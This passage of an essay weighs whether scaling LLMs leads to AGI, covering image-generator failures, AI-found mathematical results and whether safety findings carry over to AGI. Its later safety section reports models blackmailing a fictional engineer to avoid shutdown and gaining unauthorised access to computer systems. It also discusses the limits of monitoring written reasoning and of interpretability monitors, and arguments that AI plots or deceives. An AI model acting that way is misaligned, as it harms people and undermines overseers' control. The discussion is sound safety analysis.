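The leading generators have improved since GPT-4o. In June 2025 Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut, and all four pictures it produced were wrong (*Image generation*). Ten months later the programmer Simon Willison shared a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The model had also added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" without being asked (Willison 2026). This is only one picture, and both the horse and the pelican were already famous tests, but the prompt combined them in an unusual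 way. OpenAI released another version in September, but the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives neither its size nor its architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much of the latest progress came from scale.

Researchers are still trying remedies similar to those each side suggested. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) adds an explicit grammar parser to existing generators, which is close to what Marcus wanted. *Look Back to Move Forward* trains a model to revisit and edit its own pictures. Alexander had expected a similar process, drawing in stages and rechecking the prompt, to solve the remaining problems.

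### When a failure points to a missing mechanism

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, grants that a model may fail at something people find easy because it lacks a mechanism the human mind has. He adds that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do. So even if researchers correctly identify what a model is missing, it remains an open question whether AGI needs the human version of it.

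Some failures come only from a lack of size or experience. Alexander asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions for GPT-3. The child got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. The child's mistakes don't suggest a missing part of the brain that adults have. If a network makes fewer errors as it grows, with the rest of its design unchanged, that is a reason to think the errors came from its small size. If errors stay equally common through large increases in size and data, a missing mechanism becomes a more likely cause.

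When Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, it drew the wrong time. He found that it did badly with almost every time except 10:10, which watches usually show in advertisements. This suggests that the network relied too much on how watches usually look and too little on the request. But this is evidence only about the algorithm that one network learned. The same training method might produce a better algorithm in a larger network, or with more varied pictures of watches.

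A failure is stronger evidence when the network's design explains why it must happen. If CLIP gives two captions the same list of numbers, a network that receives only that list can't draw a different scene for each caption, however large the network is. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights is also based on design, so it is more serious than a list of mistakes, but it depends on an unproven claim about how much a model can learn from text in its context. Even a real limit of this kind may have a modest remedy. A better connection between language and pictures seems to have been enough to fix the error with the horse and the astronaut, without a new theory of intelligence.

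Marcus predicts that people will still easily find failures of composition at the end of 2027. Even if he is right, that alone won't settle whether scaling is enough. A better test would be to train one design at several sizes on the same data and see whether its errors on new prompts keep falling as size increases.

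## What new mathematics by AI shows

Critics inferred too much from the mistakes of image generators, and people can just as easily infer too much from a success. The most impressive successes so far are the mathematical results of 2026. Computers have checked many of the proofs, so people mostly disagree about how the systems found them and what that implies about the systems' abilities in general.

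### Originary ideas

In his 2025 debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he thinks LLMs lack the ability to come up with originary ideas, meaning ideas that the thinker arrived at and did not copy. A novel idea is one that nobody has had before, so every novel idea is originary. But an originary idea can be old, because people sometimes reinvent things. A pupil who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180° has an originary idea that is more than 2,000 years old.

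Benson-Tilsen says children do most of their learning this way. A child forms a concept of chairs largely on her own and then connects it with the word "chair". He says LLMs and image generators don't do that. He thinks people who ask whether AGI is coming are asking about this ability.

Demski replied that LLMs were already a little creative, citing Treutlein's experiment, in which models worked out the code of an unnamed function. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models had merely attached a name to mental elements they already had, which he doesn't consider the important part. His standard is high, and it makes his claim hard to test, because almost any new idea can be described as an arrangement of older ones. An eigenvector, for example, is an arrangement of matrices, lists and multiplication.

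An open problem is still a fairly good test because a model can't have copied the solution, although it may have copied every concept the solution uses.

### An algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is a type of logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions on three variables at a time, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. With 100 variables there are 2^100 choices, or about 10^30. Researchers had found faster methods than trying them all, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time for the hardest puzzles must still grow exponentially with n (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

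Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If it grew like the square root of n, for instance, a hundred times as many variables would make the exponent only ten times as large. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether there is one.

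Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had posed the question and written the mathematics the model learned from, and presumably someone told it to work on the problem, but nobody gave it hints.

The paper cites 92 works, which cover counting problems, tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions) and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In one of these works, from 2024, Björklund and Kaski had already linked a conjecture about tensors to the difficulty of another puzzle of this kind. The list suggests that the paper combines known fields in a new way, though it doesn't show which of these ideas the algorithm needs. An OpenAI model found a similar result at about the same time, and the complexity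 theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Both facts make it more likely that the necessary ideas already existed. But the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts", so it is too early to rule out a new concept.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point, and wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 stated that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole thing. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model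 Claude Fable 5. With t = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

t³z + y²t(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra.

Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). It was much less clear how the model found the map. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that he could tell only that Alpöge had used AI. Blind search is an unlikely explanation, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, far more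 than a designer of such a map can adjust (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*).

People soon found a simple idea behind the map. The polynomial x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is the product of x − 1, x − 2 and x − 3, so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one:

(x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) = (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3) = (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if someone changes one pair slightly, they can recover the new pair from the new cubic, because the root of the linear factor stays well away from the other two roots. So the operation can be reversed locally but not overall, as the counterexample requires. The remaining work is to reduce the operation to three dimensions while keeping this property, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why that succeeds.

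Van den Essen reached a counterexample with very elementary mathematics. Four days after the announcement, the mathematician Speyer gave a geometric explanation. Gao (2026) built on it in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* and extended the construction to every higher dimension. These experts found a surprising use of old concepts. The model might have reasoned the same way or quite differently, and the map alone isn't enough to tell which.

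A follow-up result has a clearer history. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model produced one with no further help. Still, the question contained a valuable hint, since mathematicians had connected the two conjectures in 2017.

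### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the computation cost at least $15 million and that the solution is 166 pages long.

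Everyone involved agrees that the agents' proof builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained this approach when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used it, also with significant help from AI, on several related equations. The approach begins with a known flow and adds small, fine ripples. The slower, large-scale motion amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, and then the process repeats with finer ripples, closer to the moment of blowup. Earlier versions needed a rough outside force, and the new work made the force smooth.

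Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much more people contributed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. On either account, people supplied the strategy and the AI carried out an extremely difficult plan. The November proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, which needs no outside force, is similar. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it follows one of the routes experts expected to work.

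### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

Claude's first attempts fell well short. In August, Scientific American described a partial result from the model. Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed and directed 60 copies of itself, while the people supervising it did little but encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of those approaches to resolve the hypothesis itself.

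Alpöge announced a full proof on November 20. This time an expert guided the model throughout, for about six weeks according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) and for months according to other accounts. Outsiders cannot easily separate the expert's contribution from the model's. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

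The proof was 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of an argument. The Lean community confirmed it the next day, but people could not read it. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, a figure he later called a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. Luke Sernau and others have since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

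It is not known whether the proof contains a new concept. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It could therefore be a vast combination of known ideas, but such a combination could still include a new central idea. Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean, told The Register in late November that nobody even knew why the theorem was true.

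### New concepts and new combinations

In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The Jacobian map and the Navier–Stokes proof fit these categories well. The other two results may fit too, but experts need to understand them better before anyone can say.

Even if all four turn out to be combinations of known ideas, that would be weak evidence that the systems can't form new concepts. Most human mathematics is the same, and Benson-Tilsen himself says that people usually have no really important ideas in a lifetime, or one if they are lucky.

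His claim that LLMs have no originary ideas is hard to maintain as he worded it. Nobody had found the Jacobian map or the 3-SAT algorithm before, so both are novel and therefore originary by his own definition. He could make the narrower claim that LLMs do not form concepts for themselves as a child does with chairs. None of the four results tests this properly, because the models had already learned a great many mathematical concepts from people. A better test would use a model trained without any linear algebra.

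De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on how capable the system is, because an argument that gives people no insight can be just as hard to find as one that does.

### Which part did the work

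Several things worked together to produce these results, so it is misleading to credit them simply to an LLM. Pretraining gave the models a wide knowledge of published mathematics, which makes it easier to connect fields whose specialists rarely meet. Reinforcement learning took the models beyond imitating that mathematics.

The models reasoned at length in writing, which let them build on their own intermediate results. The reasoning behind the 3-SAT algorithm took 14 million tokens, or about ten million words, as many as in a hundred long novels. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project also used many agents at once. If all 10,000 of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent running for a century.

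A proof checker makes this kind of effort far more productive. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded (an invented figure), 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of including at least one success. A checker could identify the correct proof, which somebody would otherwise have to find by reading thousands of plausible but wrong ones. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that none of the AI results certified in Lean had needed to be retracted, but several without certificates had.

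This matters for premise 2, that present systems work by the kind of mechanism general intelligence uses. A system that rarely produces a good idea can still solve a famous problem if it makes enough attempts and there is a reliable way to select the good one. The companies have not published how often a single attempt succeeds, so outsiders can't tell how much of the achievement came from selection.

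The 3-SAT result is the hardest to explain in this way. Fourteen million tokens shared among 10,000 agents is an average of 1,400 each, about two pages of writing, so the recorded search was fairly small. But Anthropic has not said how many other runs, or attempts at other problems, failed.

### Marcus and Aaronson on the same results

Gary Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not think it brought AGI closer. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued on November 22 that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. He also stressed the role of Lean and of mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Lean follows explicit rules, so it is the kind of symbolic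 system he has long wanted to combine with neural networks. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used brute force, and its approach did not carry over to much else.

His argument about human guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but the 3-SAT algorithm needed none. Torres also cites Quanta's report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Not every result depended on Lean, since a person can check the Jacobian map by hand. The comparison with Deep Blue is even weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude Fable 5 is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject.

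Marcus's claim about checking is better supported. He predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. A system might still learn to reason well where checking is easy and then use the same skill elsewhere, but proofs alone can't show that this happens.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who tested DALL-E 2 with Marcus in 2022, draws almost the opposite conclusion. In September he recalled that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated an AI solution to a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, as a sign that something enormous was happening. He objects to a "shell game" in which people dismiss each achievement once it happens and demand another. He thinks the news of 2026 would have looked to people twenty years ago like the beginning of a singularity,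 a runaway acceleration of AI progress.

A sceptic can answer, as Benson-Tilsen does about LLMs' other successes, that the problems may have needed less general intelligence than people supposed. Chess is a precedent, since many people once thought it required general intelligence. Aaronson's test is therefore better at showing that AI's abilities have far exceeded expectations than at showing how AI works. The test is still a fair complaint against sceptics who decide only after a machine has done a task that it never needed general intelligence.

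### Uneven results on other work

Aaronson says that the singularity is "wildly unevenly distributed" and that he still unloads the dishwasher. GPT-6 Astra's scores at its release were also uneven, with 98% on research mathematics and 41% on professional work. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but few people would be better at research mathematics than at office work.

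Theoretical physics is an intermediate case, because it uses a lot of mathematics but a correct derivation is not enough. VentureBeat describes an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, developed with Astra. The work used about 400 million tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the 3-SAT algorithm took. The proposal remains unverified, and physicists dispute it. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points, and Astra led the detailed proofs. Craig calls the result more an answer in principle than one in practice.

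People also still choose most of the questions. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at this, because the questions they came up with were boring, obviously true or obviously false. He also said in that interview that AI could not yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages, and OpenAI published one of 166 pages within two months, so his opinion about questions might go out of date too. But people posed the problems behind all four results, so the results don't show that AI can find a problem worth solving.

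The systems do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. This fits Marcus's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies have trained the models most heavily on such tasks. The systems' uneven performance is therefore no better evidence of a missing mechanism than the mistakes of image generators were.

### How far a success should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a success can reveal about mechanism. Suppose there are only two possibilities. A system either forms new concepts much as people do, or recombines known concepts on a huge scale and checks the results. All the numbers that follow are invented. Someone starts out 30% confident that the system forms concepts, and thinks that such a system would have a 90% chance of solving a certain famous problem. If r is the chance that a recombining system would solve it, their confidence after a success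 should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × r)

| Chance that a recombining system would succeed (r) | Confidence after the success that the system forms concepts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 30% |

A proof can justify a large change of mind or none at all, depending on how surprising it would be if the system only recombined known ideas. Much of the dispute over these results is about the value of r, and Aaronson's complaint about the shell game is that people raise r after seeing the result. We also can't just apply the formula again for each new theorem, because the results come from similar systems and are not independent evidence.

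We could learn more about the system's mechanism by studying the proof than from the fact that it exists. Suppose the person chose 60% for r, so that the proof raised their confidence from 30% to 39%. Experts then look for a truly new concept in the proof. The person thinks that a proof by a concept-forming system has a 50% chance of containing one, and a proof by a recombining system only a 5% chance. If the experts find one, the person's confidence should rise to 87%. If they find none, it should fall to 25%.

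## Whether safety findings about present models would carry over

Alignment research tries to give AI systems the aims people want them to have, so that they behave well even when nobody is checking. Many alignment researchers worry most about AGI, but they can only experiment on systems that already exist. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers most current LLMs pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future systems. If AGI works like an LLM, researchers can learn about it from how today's models behave and develop safeguards on them now, but many of those safeguards may fail if AGI works differently.

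### Ruthenis's argument

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, defended the older, mostly theoretical case for fearing AGI against people who had become more optimistic by studying LLMs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The systems to fear resemble people in how they model the world and act to reach their goals, but have far more processing power and different values.
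2. Such systems can plot. They can privately compare actions by their likely consequences, and deceive people if that serves their goals.
3. LLMs show no sign of hidden plotting, and their training may never produce it.
4. LLMs are therefore a different kind of system, and their good behaviour says little about AGI.

The first two premises generalise from humans, the only known example of such a system. The third comes from the optimists, who often said that fearing a scheming LLM meant imagining a tiny person inside it. Ruthenis agreed that there was no tiny person, and both sides could accept that if LLMs show what AGI will be like, AGI will not plot. The optimists were confident that LLMs do show this, so they concluded that AGI would be fairly safe. Ruthenis, who was more confident that AGI would be able to plot, concluded that LLMs are not on the way to AGI. Both arguments are valid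 but start from different premises, so logic alone cannot decide between them.

Ruthenis thinks LLMs are safe for the same reason they are limited. With the training methods of 2023, a company could make them a thousand times larger without danger, but they would never invent whole new fields of science on their own. An engineer who had correctly concluded that LLMs were safe might then remove this limit with a small change to the architecture, and not notice the danger because they still thought of the result as an LLM.

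The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which makes human-like pursuit of goals part of the definition of AGI. If AGI instead means a system that can learn whatever people can learn, then saying it must be able to plot is a separate claim. Ruthenis makes that claim, and says that no system could automate all research without reasoning about consequences. That is plausible, since even planning an experiment involves comparing actions by their expected results. But a system could plan this way without hiding its plans or having goals that conflict with people's.

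### What the replies changed

One commenter replied that an LLM might do its planning in writing, where people could read it, while being too weak to plan much in a single pass through its layers. The commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while still this weak in a single pass. Another thought the chance was much higher, because written reasoning greatly extends what a transformer can compute. Ruthenis expected written reasoning to need so much computation that a new architecture would reach AGI first. That expectation looks doubtful, because in 2026 models found important mathematical results by reasoning in writing for millions of tokens.

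Another objection was that "nearly no data" treats AGI as all or nothing, when systems can be more or less capable and more or less driven by their own goals. Researchers can therefore ask how much goal-directedness each level of capability requires. People usually have to offer an animal something it wants, such as food, to get it to do something, but LLMs turned out to be useful without anything similar. The commenter compared this to capturing an animal as clever as a chimpanzee from a planet of feared aliens and finding that it would happily summarise novels. Ruthenis replied that if a tribe adopted a puppy from a nearby advanced civilisation, the puppy's loyalty would not show that the civilisation meant the tribe no harm.

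The commenter estimated that LLMs were perhaps 1.5 or 2 times as likely to have turned out this way if AI can greatly speed up science without dangerously pursuing goals as if it can't. Someone who started 50% confident that AI can do this should then be 60% or 67% confident, and someone who started at 20% should move to 27% or 33%. Those changes are too small to settle the question, but they are larger than one would expect from "nearly no data."

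A third commenter questioned the comparison with humans, pointing out that humans also tend to care about one another and have not destroyed the world. An analogy is only useful if the same cause operates in both cases. For example, engineers can use an electronic circuit to predict how a spring will move because similar equations govern both. To predict that AGI will plot as people can, someone would have to identify what produces plotting in people and show that AGI will have it too. Optimists who reason from LLMs to AGI would likewise have to show that whatever produces the behavior they see in LLMs will also be present in AGI.

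Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it. Ruthenis then made a narrower claim, that what an LLM computes in a single pass may leave out important parts of how an AGI would think, so nobody should assume that AGI will have the same limits. Ruthenis also accepted that present training methods provide some data about how rewards and gradient descent shape a network, but still thought that LLMs and AGI are probably different kinds of system.

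### Misbehaviour since 2023

The third premise, that LLMs lack the feared traits, is much weaker now. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes real incidents. In three, a mistake in the set-up of a test connected Claude models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

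These actions resemble what Ruthenis feared more than the behaviour of 2023 chatbots did, but the mechanism may be different. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In one of the paper's tests, the model misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The models also often wrote out their reasons for the blackmail rather than hiding them.

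A model can act harmfully because it has a lasting goal or because it is imitating a story, just as two very different networks can produce the same drawing of a skull. The difference matters for AGI because training on new stories might correct a habit learned from stories but do little about a goal that came from something else.

Ruthenis could reasonably defend the essay's warning by replying that after 2023 companies added a great deal of reinforcement learning to training and turned chatbots into agents, which is close to the scenario it described. But if a series of ordinary changes can bring LLMs closer to the feared systems, the two differ partly in degree, and observing LLMs as they change provides relevant data.

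### Which resemblance each finding needs

Safety findings depend to different degrees on the four ways in which AGI could resemble today's LLMs.

| Kind of finding | What AGI would have to share | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of training improves behaviour | Much of the training recipe, especially pretraining on human text | Learning without human text, or weights that keep changing during use |
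| Written reasoning reveals plans | An architecture that needs words for long reasoning, and training that keeps the words informative | A way to pass rich information between steps without words |
| Internal activity has a certain meaning | Similar learned algorithms and, for some tools, particular parts of the architecture | Unfamiliar internal concepts, or a network that has no language |
| Goal-directed agents tend to act in certain ways | None of these, as long as AGI meets the theory's assumptions | An AGI without stable goals |

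The training that shapes an LLM's behaviour depends heavily on human text. Pretraining teaches the model how characters of many kinds behave, including the AIs of science fiction, and later training strengthens the character the company wants. The system David Silver hopes to build would use no human data, so it would have no such characters to draw on. Broader lessons might still apply to it, such as that a system may learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward. If an AGI's weights also kept changing during use, its good behaviour would have to persist through everything it learned after release.

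Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning depends on the model needing to put that reasoning into words. An LLM has to do this for much of a long argument because one pass can compute only a limited amount. A full-bandwidth transformer, which also sends its top layer's output back to the bottom, might need words much less. An AGI could therefore share almost everything with today's LLMs and still be much harder to monitor this way.

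Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less reliable even without a new design. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

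Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity directly, but their tools also make assumptions about the network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the LLM they want to study. One learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the LLM into a description in words, and the other learns to recover the numbers from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The training does not directly require the descriptions to be accurate or readable, but they became more informative as it continued. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

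This tool needs a network that already has language. To study one that had learned only from video or games, researchers would probably have to connect it to a separate language model, and the two might not represent things in the same way. This would matter less if capable networks converge on similar representations, but so far the evidence for convergence is mostly about broad categories.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons from the step that follows attention in a transformer to detect harmful text. When one of these neurons is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to a running total that passes up through the layers. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because these neurons are separate from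 attention, the approach might still work if another operation replaced attention, but researchers would have to find out again what each neuron did.

The same work shows why judging a safety method only by behaviour can be risky. Some training is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

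Theoretical arguments can apply to AGI even if it doesn't resemble LLMs. For example, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. This argument would apply to a transformer, a JEPA or a design nobody has thought of yet, but only if the system pursues goals consistently over time and across situations. An AGI might instead act on many habits that different circumstances trigger, or pursue a goal only when someone gives it one. The theorem about world models has a similar limit, since it covers any architecture but only agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals.

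### How far training has carried over

Nobody can yet test whether a safety method works on AGI, but researchers can test whether training in one kind of situation improves behaviour in another. Kutasov and colleagues did this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measuring how often it misbehaved in staged scenarios. In these scenarios, an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

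| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. In the training examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, while in the test the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. This depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was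 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations like those in the test did not improve the audit results. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test can therefore show only that the model was trained on similar situations.

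Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Safety training can fail to carry over even when a model's architecture stays the same and only its work changes. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. That had worked well enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the model to act as an agent.

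Kutasov and colleagues used fairly small or older models, and say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because Kutasov's experiments show that some carefully designed training can carry over to quite different situations, while Lindsey's statement suggests that much alignment training in practice does not.

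The interpretability team that Lindsey describes used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models have misbehaved and their written reasoning may become less informative. The team found it hard to reach a complete account of a network's mechanisms, but has made progress in translating internal activity into text. Monitors based on tools that do this already run on Anthropic's models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

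Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. This makes sense if the next few generations of models are already dangerous. But a theory of how networks form concepts and goals may be easier to adapt to a new kind of system than tools designed for present models.

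### Why another LLM is a limited test

Safety methods can also carry over from one model to another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

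However, a model 4.7 times larger is still similar to the smaller one, and the increase is small compared with the hundredfold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Successive LLMs also share most of their architecture and training recipe, and learn from much of the same text. A method that works on five of them may depend on a feature that all five share but a new design could lack, so the five results are not independent tests.

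Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values after pretraining and before the usual alignment training. Two models with the same architecture and identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had read different documents. The effect of a safety method thus depends partly on what the network has already learned, and an AGI with a different training history might learn something different from the same examples.

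Companies also revise their methods. Anthropic has used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* on every main model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of the training. Its record is better evidence that a company can keep adapting its methods than that any one method will keep working unchanged.

A more demanding test would apply the same safety training to several existing designs, for example an ordinary transformer, a full-bandwidth transformer and a network without attention, such as Mamba. If the training worked equally well on all of them, it would probably not depend on the details of attention. But all three would learn from human text by gradient descent, so success would be only weak evidence that the training would work on a system like Silver's.

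### Present models or general theory

One argument for concentrating safety research on present models is that AGI may be developed from them. Christiano gave this reason for starting with prosaic AI, and it does not require AGI to be an LLM. If a safeguard has an even chance of carrying over to AGI, its expected value for AGI is half what it would be if it were certain to carry over, which may still be large. A safeguard that doesn't carry over may still lead to later ones that do. Work on present models is also useful now because they can already cause harm.

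Some of this work would be useful whatever AGI turns out to be like. The agents used by Chen, Wen and Kirchner did safety research themselves, and could in principle also study a new design. So far they have succeeded on problems where a test can measure the results. Research is much harder to automate when people can't reliably tell whether the answer is right, and whether a new kind of AGI is deceiving them may be a question of this kind.

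Experiments have also corrected theory. Before LLMs, theorists expected that it would be difficult even to get an AI to understand what people want. They worried about how to ask an AI to rescue someone's mother from a burning building without first specifying everything the person valued. That worry now looks less serious because LLMs usually understand what such a request leaves unsaid, though a model that understands what people want may still not reliably act on it.

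The other conclusion is to work on theory that doesn't depend on any particular design. This theory would help most if AGI arrives through a sudden change of method, because there may be little time to repeat years of experiments. If the missing algorithm runs on a gaming graphics card, as Byrnes expects, it could be widely used soon after it is discovered. A theory of how learning systems come to have goals would then be more useful than a detailed map of an older model's neurons.

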